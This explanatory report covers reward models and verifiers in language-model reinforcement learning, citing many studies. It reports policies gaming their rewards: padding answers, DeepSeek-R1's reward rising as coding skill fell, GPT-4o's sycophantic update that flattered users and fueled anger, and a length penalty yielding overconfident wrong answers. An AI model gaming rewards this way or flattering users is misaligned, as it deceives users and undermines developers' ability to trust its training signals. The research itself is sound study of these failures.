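In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule explained 97 to 99% of the variation. If the rule holds generally, collecting more data raises the achievable gain only slowly. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 10.3 to 12.6, which increases the achievable gain by about 11%, ignoring constants. The rule describes the maximum gain, so it doesn't predict how fast quality falls when a policy moves too far.

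### Larger reward models

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tested how a reward model's size affects the reasoning model trained with it. They trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with the same recipe. They measured the resulting policies' performance on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult user requests. ArenaHard also has a style-controlled score, which tries to separate an answer's substance from its length and formatting.

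With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the ArenaHard result depended heavily on whether style control was on, because the policy was raising its reward by writing longer answers, as the training curves showed. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy reached the highest ArenaHard score under style control. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME was also about 3% higher than with the smallest reward model. Scores on programming benchmarks differed by less than 1%.

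The smaller reward model also made training unstable. With a drift penalty alone, the best checkpoint before the run collapsed came at step 350. Wang and colleagues then changed how they averaged the training loss, so that long rollouts no longer counted for more than short ones, and the best checkpoint moved to step 550. Squeezing each normalized reward into the range from −1 to 1, which limits the effect of outliers, moved it to step 950. Across the three runs, the ordinary ArenaHard score rose from 46.6 to 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-controlled score went from 43.1 to 46.6 to 45.8. The last change therefore raised the ordinary score without a gain in substance measurable on this benchmark.

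The 72-billion-parameter reward model did not need these measures. In a test on a different policy, which had 8 billion parameters, the style-controlled score was 89.4 without any of the three measures, including the drift penalty, and 89.1 with them.

This is good evidence that a better reward model reduces the problem, and it agrees with what Gao and colleagues found at much smaller sizes. But developers can't simply pick the reward model with the best benchmark score. Wang and colleagues found that a higher score on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, did not always produce a better policy. Lamparth and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which the top-scoring reward model on RewardBench produced the weakest of four policies, although the policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who studied ten reward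 models and found a rank correlation of 0.61 between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy after PPO, which makes accuracy a useful guide but leaves much of the outcome unexplained.

### DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o

An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* describes the reward hacking that led its developers to use preference rewards only at the end of training. In a run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. Balancing the lengths of the reward model's training pairs had not prevented this, and the paper doesn't identify which features the policy exploited.

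Two details of the setup may help explain the result. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user sees, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, so it gave no direct signal when the reasoning got worse. The drift penalty was also weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the developers replaced the frozen copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, which let the model drift further each time. They kept most of these settings for the final stage. They stopped after 400 steps of preference rewards, a practical form of the early stopping that Gao's curves suggest.

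OpenAI had a more public failure on April 24 and 25, 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

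The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's account is weaker evidence about cause than a controlled experiment because the company changed several things at once, including the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI also called its account an early assessment and did not explain how it turned the ratings into a reward.

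OpenAI reported that its automated evaluations before release looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It had no specific test for sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had gone into the reward, so a bias in those ratings would have raised both the reward and the test result.

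### Correcting the reward model

Like the projection method in the previous section, CIRM (Causal Intervention for Reward Models) corrects a reward model without retraining it. Shinoda and colleagues take 500 pairs from RewardBench and measure how each neuron's activation correlates with five features: length, number of paragraphs, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then fix the most strongly correlated neurons at their median values, so that these neurons contribute the same amount to every answer's score.

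CIRM changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% of those in FsfairX, which has 7 billion. The direct effect was small. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better answer has the plainer style, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX. A simple length penalty raised accuracy there to 51.3% for GRM and 59.6% for FsfairX, but lowered it on the easy part, where the better answer has the richer style. CIRM mostly avoided that trade-off.

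To test the effect on a policy, Shinoda and colleagues had the reward models label answers to 60,000 prompts and trained two language models on the labels with DPO. Correcting GRM with CIRM raised the Llama policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 47.5% to 50.1% and its length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%. Labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model gave 49.6% and 40.6%. With a Gemma policy, the same correction slightly lowered the ordinary win rate.

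The results for FsfairX are harder to interpret. Win rates improved for both policies, but the corrected reward model scored the longer answer higher in 63.4% of the labeled pairs, compared with 63.2% before the correction, so weaker length bias doesn't explain the improvement. DPO on labels collected once is also a less demanding test than reinforcement learning, in which the policy can keep producing new answers that exploit the corrected reward model.

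*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) changes only the weights of the reward model's final layer. Removing a feature's direction from these weights has the same effect on the score as projecting it out of the activations. BiasReducer differs from the projection method in how it chooses the directions, the strengths and the features to correct. It learns the directions from preference data and from rewrites that change one feature at a time. For each feature, it uses the strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs too much. Given a new dataset, it ranks the features by how closely the reward follows them and how much each correction would change the scores, which requires no preference labels.

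Across five reward models, the version that combines several corrections raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of pairs Liu and colleagues built so that style and human preference conflict. The last gain is the largest, but it only brings average accuracy to about the level of random guessing.

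They also trained two policies with GRPO against one of the reward models, before and after correction. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results.

| Policy and training reward | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Mean words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward model | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, corrected reward model | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
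| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward model | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, corrected reward model | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The original reward model made both policies wordier and more sycophantic, and the correction prevented most or all of this without lowering judged quality. These results are better evidence than benchmark accuracy because they measure what the policies wrote after training.

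### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Correcting one bias in a reward model can give the policy a stronger incentive to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the previous section's table. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the policies on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without answer options.

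| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy became more confident while giving more wrong answers. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy saved tokens by dropping hedges, which reward models already score lower. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

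The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 from lower accuracy and the rest from higher confidence. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a length penalty can do serious damage than that pressure moves from length to confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward came to depend more on confidence, and they used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The accuracy estimate at λ = 8 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

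Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, but the trained policy will write different answers, which depend partly on the policy that training starts from. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. To tell these apart, developers have to optimize a policy against the corrected reward, then measure the true quality of its answers and the features that the correction did not target.

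A published correction for length, which subtracts the estimated average reward at each length, shows how a fixed test can mislead. Over all answers to AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute value. But best-of-n sampling and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average correlation grew slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it went from +0.09 to −0.23, so the model went from mildly favoring longer answers to more strongly favoring shorter ones. When AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the best of several solutions to GSM8K problems, the correction lowered its accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

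The projection method did better in the same tests. It reduced the correlation within prompts for all five reward models on AlpacaEval and improved the chosen answers for four of them. Lamparth and Fein worked on both the method and this evaluation.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference-based training and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the new tests. Another twelve showed that the policy improved but did not check the other features that could have changed. Liu and colleagues' GRPO comparison measures sycophancy, length and verbosity, but not stated confidence or factual accuracy, which changed in the length-penalty experiment.

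## How does symbolic answer checking work, and how often does it reject correct answers?

A rule-based verifier for mathematics compares only the final answer with the reference, so a policy can't get a higher reward from it by writing at length, sounding confident or flattering the user. Its typical error is a false negative, in which it rejects a correct answer written in a form that its rules don't cover.

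### From a rollout to a reward

Suppose a probability question has the reference answer 0.5, and a rollout ends with "so the probability is `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`". The formula is in LaTeX, the typesetting notation language models usually use for math, and `\boxed` draws a frame around the final answer. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a popular open-source verifier, processes such a rollout in four steps.

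1. Extraction. The program searches the rollout with a list of text patterns, from the most specific answer formats to the most general. When a pattern matches in several places, it tries the last match first. It keeps the first match that it can turn into a mathematical expression, here `\frac{1}{2}`.
2. Normalization. It strips out styling commands, units and stray spaces, and repairs common mistakes such as `\frac13` for 1/3. It also turns 10% into 0.1 and "x = 1" into 1.
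3. Parsing. A grammar converts the cleaned text into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The rollout's answer becomes the fraction 1/2, and the reference becomes the decimal 0.5.
4. Comparison. The program tests whether the two strings match and whether the expressions have the same structure, so that a + b equals b + a. It also tests whether their values agree to a set precision and whether their difference simplifies to zero.

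1/2 and 0.5 differ as strings and in structure, but their values are equal, so the reward is 1. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* documents a similar checker that also treats this pair as equal. The last test, for formulas, checks whether subtracting one from the other leaves zero, as it does for (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1. If every test fails, the reward is 0.

Rules have more trouble when two answers are equal only in the context of the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives two examples: 0.5π and 90°, and "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Math-Verify removes units so that "10 cm" matches a reference of 10. As a result, it fails to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", because 3 does not equal 180, and it would wrongly match "3 hours" with "3 minutes". Similarly, a verifier that drops the degree sign compares 90 with 0.5π, which is about 1.571. Programmers can add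 conversions for degrees and hours, but each new unit or convention needs its own rule. The question often shows which rule applies, but Math-Verify compares the answers without using the question.

Notation causes similar errors in pure algebra. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a model had to find how many times the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The reference answer is C_n^4, which denotes the number of ways to choose 4 of n corners, and the model answered n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. The two are equal for every n, but a rule-based verifier rejected the model's answer.

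### Precision and recall

To measure how often this happens, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four maths datasets that developers use for reinforcement learning. They collected two answers to each question from four models of different strengths, for a total of 8,000 answers. GPT-4o labeled each answer as matching the reference or not. As a check, two people labeled 1,000 examples, including some from a science dataset. Their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

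They compared three rule-based verifiers on the answers from one of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. One verifier comes with the training framework VERL and mostly matches strings. The Qwen-Math verifier and Math-Verify both parse LaTeX. On maths, all three had a precision of 0.99 or higher, so nearly every answer they accepted was correct. Their recall was lower:

| Dataset | VERL (string matching) | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
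| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Average of the four | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Huang and colleagues find that VERL's string matching rejects an average of 14% of correct maths answers, which then receive no reward. The other two rule-based verifiers they test reject 7 to 8% on average. The paper gives 86% as the average recall of rule-based verifiers, but that figure is for VERL's string matching alone. On Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset, string matching rejects 22% of correct answers and Math-Verify rejects 12%. Gupta and Joshi cite a separate study of 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones.

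Recall was also lower for stronger models, with Math-Verify averaging 0.92 on the two reasoning models and more on the two weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only the stronger models can solve. Because the models' sets of correct answers differ, the result doesn't show that a stronger model writes the same answer less readably. But a policy that improves during training will start to solve questions whose answers are harder to check.

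The science dataset covers subjects such as physics and finance, and its answers are more varied and less structured. Math-Verify rejected more than half of the correct answers in this dataset, although its precision was 0.98.

### An audit of rejected answers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answer each question in Big-Math four times, then scored the answers with Prime Verifier, another widely used rule-based program. It rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct. Xu and colleagues reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found that the models had misjudged one.

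The 38.5% figure is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. The dataset has over 250,000 questions, so the model produced about a million answers. If nearly all the answers that Prime Verifier accepted were correct, it rejected roughly a tenth of the correct ones, which is consistent with the recall that Huang and colleagues measured. The 38.5% figure matters most to developers who inspect failed rollouts to learn what a policy can't do, because more than a third of the answers marked wrong were correct.

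The most common cause was ordinary language in the reference or the answer, followed by formatting and then notation. Xu and colleagues give example pairs for each kind of false negative, including these:

| Reference | Model's answer | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any odd number of participants | odd | Wording |
| 16, 3, 1, 1 | w = 16, d = 3, a = 1, b = 1 | Variables named |
| 18.8° | 18.8 | Unit missing |
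| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | Interval or inequality |
| 1 ± √19 | 1 + √19, 1 − √19 | Solutions listed separately |
| 600/7 | 85.71 | Rounded decimal |

Some of these cases are debatable. A strict teacher might mark 85.71 wrong if the question asked for an exact value, so the 38.5% depends partly on how much rounding and informality the judges allowed.

### An audit of verifier settings

A verifier's settings also affect which answers it rejects. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their mathematical value, such as adding a full stop or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`, which prints the same fraction larger. Any rejection of such a rewrite is a false negative by construction, so no judge has to decide whether the answer was correct. Xin tested four configurations, two of them from Math-Verify:

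| Configuration | Rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| String normalizer from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Cascade of string, numeric and SymPy tests | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions and similar forms (52%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction only | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

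The two Math-Verify configurations gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. Both accepted `\frac{1}{2}` and rejected the same fraction with a full stop after it. Simple text cleaning would fix most of these failures, although people had usually blamed such failures on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. The cascade gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites and was right about the rest.

Xin added stray line breaks and full stops to answers more often than models do, so the acceptance rates are not estimates of recall. Xin also scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewriting it claims to handle, so the four rates don't cover exactly the same rewrites. Without the 2,000 synthetic references, the range narrows to 57.5–88.3%. Xin calls LaTeX extraction the library's default, but Hugging Face documents a default that looks for both LaTeX and plain expressions, and recommends it for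 models' answers. The two lowest of the four rates therefore don't describe the recommended setup.

Xin also tested answers that were off by one. The cascade treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, so it wrongly accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more (for example, 10,001 for 10,000). It rejected every one when the reference was below 10,000. The other three configurations rejected all the off-by-one answers.

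### What a false negative does in GRPO

Suppose a geometry question has the reference π/2, and two of four rollouts are correct. With accurate rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Now suppose the verifier rejects one correct rollout because it ends in 90°. The rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, as in the prime-number example:

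| Rollout | Advantage with accurate rewards | Advantage after the false negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, ends in π/2 | +1 | +1.73 |
| Correct, ends in 90° | +1 | −0.58 |
| Incorrect | −1 | −0.58 |
| Incorrect | −1 | −0.58 |

The update now makes every token of the rejected rollout less likely, including its correct reasoning, just as it does for the two incorrect rollouts. It also more strongly reinforces the rollout that ended in π/2. If the two correct rollouts differ only in notation, the policy mostly learns to use the format the verifier accepts, which is fairly harmless. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to add `\boxed{}` to pass Math-Verify. But if the rejected rollout used a different method that naturally gives an answer in degrees, the policy also becomes less likely to use that method.

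If the verifier rejects every correct rollout in a group, all the rollouts get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. This matters most on hard questions, where correct rollouts are rare. Suppose a policy solves a question 10% of the time and the trainer samples eight rollouts. With a perfect verifier, the chance that at least one rollout is rewarded is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If the verifier's errors are independent, a recall of 0.86 lowers that chance to 51%, and Math-Verify's recall of 0.47 on science questions lowers it to 32%.

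Xu and colleagues observed this loss in GRPO training. Early in a run with a Qwen model, Prime Verifier rejected every rollout for 50% of the prompts, while their language-model judges did so for only 35%. By the end, 46.7% of the prompts had produced at least one false negative. These shares are probably higher than they would be on randomly chosen questions, because Xu and colleagues had picked questions with low measured success rates, which can result from the verifier rejecting correct answers.

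Xin (2026) found in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* that verifier errors also tend to occur together in the same group. In 24,998 groups of eight rollouts from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. One reason may be that rollouts for one prompt often express the answer in the same form, although Xin notes that shared difficulty could also explain part of the correlation. When errors cluster, the usual harm is that some questions never produce a reward. Updates that push the policy away from a correct answer are rarer, because they require the verifier to accept one rollout in the group and reject another correct one.

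Xin also scored the same rollouts under four rule-based configurations, different from the four in the audit, and recalculated the advantages. Switching from one configuration to another changed the sign of at least one advantage in at most 0.83% of groups, because most of the answers were clean, boxed and easy to check. The choice between these configurations mattered much less on real rollouts than might be expected from the audit of rewritten answers. But the comparison can't measure how often an advantage has the wrong sign, because a correct answer that all four configurations reject doesn't count as a change.

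### Better parsing

Parsing helps most where the existing rules are crude. Hugging Face's public leaderboard of open models used to require every maths answer to end with a fixed sentence beginning "Final answer is". Its checker missed a correct 7/9 in a sentence with other wording, couldn't parse intervals or matrices, and didn't accept 0.333333 for 1/3. Hugging Face then rescored all 3,751 models with Math-Verify. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the models were credited with solving 61 more of the 1,324 problems on average, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because the old checker couldn't read their boxed answers. If the old rules had been used to assign rewards in training, they would have rejected the same correct answers.

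Looser rules can also accept answers that don't deserve a reward. By default, Math-Verify rejects "1 < x < 2" when the reference is the interval (1, 2), although it accepts the interval when the reference is the inequality. Hugging Face chose this because a model asked to solve an inequality might otherwise learn to repeat the one in the question. Xu and colleagues count the rejection of k < −5 for (−∞, −5) as a false negative, and it is one if the model worked out that k < −5, but a program that compares only the two answers can't tell whether the model solved the inequality or copied it.

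Parsing also helps little when the answer is a phrase. A language model used as a verifier can match "odd" with "any odd number of participants", but such verifiers make their own errors.

### Prescribed formats and multiple references

Prescribing an answer format makes extraction more reliable. Gupta and Joshi report that changing only the extraction method can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. Hugging Face recommends telling the model to put its final answer in a box and having Math-Verify look there first. For training, it also recommends turning off some of the repairs to malformed LaTeX, so that only valid notation earns a reward. This deliberately rejects some mathematically correct answers, but the policy can learn to avoid this because the format is the same for every question.

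The policy never sees the reference, so it can't similarly learn whether the answer is written as π/2 or 90°. The prompt can ask for radians, a fraction in lowest terms or two decimal places, but someone then has to write an instruction for each question to match its reference.

Another remedy is to store several references and accept a rollout that matches any of them. Of these remedies, only this one helps when a question has several different correct answers, as when it asks for any number with a certain property, because better parsing can't match answers that aren't equal. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found many such DeepScaleR questions in a dataset of model answers that earlier researchers had labeled incorrect. They used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each question, then checked the model answers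 against the lists. For 9.0% of the dataset, the original reference had given only some of the valid answers. They removed 16.4% of the dataset as correct or possibly correct, because of these incomplete references and equivalent forms that the original check had missed.

Zhu and Kang's method would be riskier as a way to produce rewards. They wanted to remove correct answers from a collection of wrong ones, so an error by GPT-5 Pro could only remove a usable example. But if a trainer adds a wrong answer to the list of references, every rollout that gives this answer earns a full reward.

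### Choosing questions with short answers

The simplest way to avoid false negatives is to train only on questions whose answers are easy to compare, such as whole numbers. All answers in the AIME competition, for example, are integers from 0 to 999. Developers often filter their training data for such questions. Even so, in Huang and colleagues' test, Math-Verify rejected 6% of correct answers on DeepScaleR, the dataset that Xu and colleagues use as their example of easily checked questions.

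Filtering removes questions whose answers are sets, intervals, long formulas or phrases, and Xu and colleagues measured how this affects the trained model. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions from DeepScaleR and another on 5,000 Big-Math questions known to cause false negatives, using Prime Verifier for the rewards in both runs. They tested both models on 250 questions with answers that are hard to check, and had a language model judge the results. The model trained on DeepScaleR scored 53.0%, and the one trained on Big-Math scored 58.6% despite its less accurate rewards. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model, the scores were 55.8% and 62.7%.

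Results on ordinary benchmarks were mixed. Qwen2.5-7B had almost the same accuracy on MATH with either training set, but scored 6 points higher on AMC, another American competition, when trained on Big-Math. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8 points higher on AMC when trained on DeepScaleR. Big-Math's advantage on hard-to-check questions may come partly from similarity between the training and test questions. Half of the 250 test questions came from Big-Math, although Xu and colleagues kept them out of the training set.

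This filter removes proofs, explanations, summaries and plans from training altogether because they have no final answer to extract. In science, it favors calculations over questions that ask for a mechanism or a reason. Some questions can be rewritten to have a numerical answer, but the reward then depends only on the number, and a policy can reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

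## How does an edit-distance reward work, and when does it mislead?

A verifier can compare a program repair with a reference patch as text, even though the repair has no short final answer to extract. An edit-distance reward is based on the number of character edits needed to turn one into the other. It gives partial credit to nearly every rollout without running the code. But it measures differences in text rather than behavior, so a wrong repair that resembles the reference can score higher than a correct one written differently.

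### Levenshtein distance and Python's difflib

The Levenshtein distance D between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, give the standard way to compute it. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of the rollout and the first j characters of the reference. If i is 0 the distance is j, and if j is 0 it is i. Otherwise

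D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c )

where c is 0 if the rollout's i-th character equals the reference's j-th character, and 1 if it doesn't. The three options correspond to deleting a character, inserting one, and keeping or substituting one. A program fills in a table of these values until it reaches the ends of both strings.

To turn the distance into a reward between 0 and 1, developers can use

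r = max(0, 1 − D/n)

where n is the length of the longer string. D never exceeds n, so the maximum with 0 only matters in variants that divide by the length of the reference instead.

Python's standard library has a similar measure in its difflib module:

r = 2M/T

Here T is the total number of characters in the two strings, and M is the number of characters in the blocks that match. The program finds the longest block that the strings share, then searches for further matches to the left and right of it. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) calls this gestalt pattern matching. It measures matching blocks rather than the smallest number of edits, so it isn't strictly an edit distance. The program never reconsiders a block it has chosen, so it can miss a better overall match, and the result can depend on the order of the strings. Comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25, but reversing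 the order gives 0.5.

Suppose the reference is `return a + b`, which has 12 characters, and a and b are numbers.

| Rollout | Correct? | D | 1 − D/n | M | 2M/T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `return a - b` | No | 1 | 0.917 | 11 | 0.917 |
| `return b + a` | Yes | 2 | 0.833 | 10 | 0.833 |
| `return sum([a, b])` | Yes | 9 | 0.500 | 10 | 0.667 |

Both measures score the wrong program above the two correct ones. They give the same scores in the first two rows because those strings differ from the reference only by substitutions. In the third, difflib gives a higher score because it penalizes the extra characters less.

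GRPO would reinforce this mistake strongly, because it discards the scale of the rewards. In a group with one `return a - b` and three copies of `return b + a`, the wrong rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each correct one gets −0.58, although the two answers' scores differ by only 0.083.

### SWE-RL

The best-known use of this kind of reward is *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), a method from Meta that trains models to repair real software. It uses GitHub pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. The researchers collected GitHub's public activity from January 2015 to August 2024 and copied 4.6 million code repositories. They kept only merged pull requests, meaning those the project had accepted, and removed automated and low-quality ones, which left about 11 million. They also excluded every repository in SWE-bench, the benchmark they planned to use.

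For reinforcement learning, Wei and colleagues selected pull requests linked to at least one issue that describes a bug. The prompt contains the issue and the full text of the relevant files, and the model reasons about the problem before writing its edits. In early experiments, the prompts contained only files that the developers had changed, and the model learned to edit every file it was shown. Wei and colleagues therefore added related files that needed no change.

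A program converts the policy's edits into a patch and computes the reward:

- −1 if the edits are in the wrong format
- otherwise, difflib's similarity between the policy's patch and the reference patch, from 0 to 1

SWE-RL trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO for 1,600 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. The model solved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues that people have checked. In February 2025, this was the best reported result for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters.

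That score depended on running code at test time, although the training reward did not. The model wrote 500 candidate patches for each issue, and a separate procedure ran tests, including ones the model had written, to choose which patch to submit. With 20 candidates, the score was 33.6%.

A simpler comparison gives a better idea of what the reward taught the model. Wei and colleagues gave three models the files that needed fixing and let each write one patch:

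| Model | Correct format | Issues solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| After SWE-RL | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement over the original model came from learning the edit format. The original solved 16.6% when its answer was chosen by a vote among 20 attempts, with badly formatted ones removed. But formatting can't explain the 5.2-point lead over supervised fine-tuning, which produced correctly formatted edits slightly more often.

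The reward also preserved other abilities better than imitation did. On HumanEval+, a test of writing short functions, SWE-RL raised the score from 76.2% to 79.9%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 73.2%. SWE-RL also raised the MATH score from 63.2% to 73.7%, but most of that gain came from following the required answer format, since the original model scored 70.9% when the graders also accepted boxed answers. Both the reward and imitation favor outputs that resemble a reference, but with the reward, the policy writes its own reasoning and learns from its own attempts.

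Wei and colleagues then replaced similarity with exact match, so that a correctly formatted patch earned 1 if it was identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. The average reward was still about zero at the end of training, because real patches vary too much for the policy to reproduce one exactly. The policy learned the format about as well as the one trained on similarity, because malformed edits still earned −1, but it was worse at repairs.

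This shows that partial credit for text similarity is much better than no credit, but exact match is a very weak baseline. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep the policy from exploring repairs that differ from the reference but work equally well.

In December 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that a model one-fifth the size scored 43.1% on SWE-bench Verified with one patch per issue, and 53.8% when it could generate many patches and use tests to choose among them. The strongest models of late 2026 score far higher than both.

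### A learned reward that did better

Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared string similarity with a learned reward more directly in *Satori-SWE*. They trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards, after a small amount of supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how many of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified each version solved and how many of its patches had correct syntax.

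| Training | Issues solved | Correct syntax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 137 | 427 |
| String similarity | 140.7 | 478 |
| Learned reward | 171 | 404 |
| Both | 179.3 | over 470 |

Training on string similarity improved the syntax of the patches but hardly helped the model solve more issues. It solved 3.7 more, a small gain given the reported uncertainty of ±2.5 for the starting model. Training on the learned reward added 34 solved issues but produced more syntax errors, and combining the two rewards did best. Of the patches with correct syntax, 32% solved their issue before training, 29% after training on string similarity, and 42% after training on the learned reward. The drop to 29% may be partly because some of the extra well-formed patches were for harder issues, but string similarity evidently taught the model more about writing text that looks like a patch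 than about fixing bugs.

Zeng and colleagues trained their learned reward, a classifier, on 56,797 patches for 1,889 issues, with each patch labeled by whether it had resolved its issue. The classifier's input is the issue, the original code and the proposed patch, without a reference. Reward models are typically trained on preferences rather than correctness, so this result is not evidence that a model of human preferences would score patches well.

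The classifier can still make exploitable errors. Zeng and colleagues also used it to pick the best of several patches, and found that its choices could become unstable as the number of patches grew. Gao and colleagues' results on overoptimization give a reason to expect this, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a patch that an imperfect scorer overrates.

Differences in the starting models and the amount of training partly explain why the two experiments seem to disagree. SWE-RL began with a model that got the format right only 12% of the time, so a reward that teaches format could help it a lot. The model Zeng and colleagues started with already wrote correct syntax for 85% of the issues. SWE-RL also used far more data than Zeng and colleagues, who trained on about 22,000 issues for a single pass. String similarity might have helped their model more in a longer run.

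### Lexical and semantic similarity

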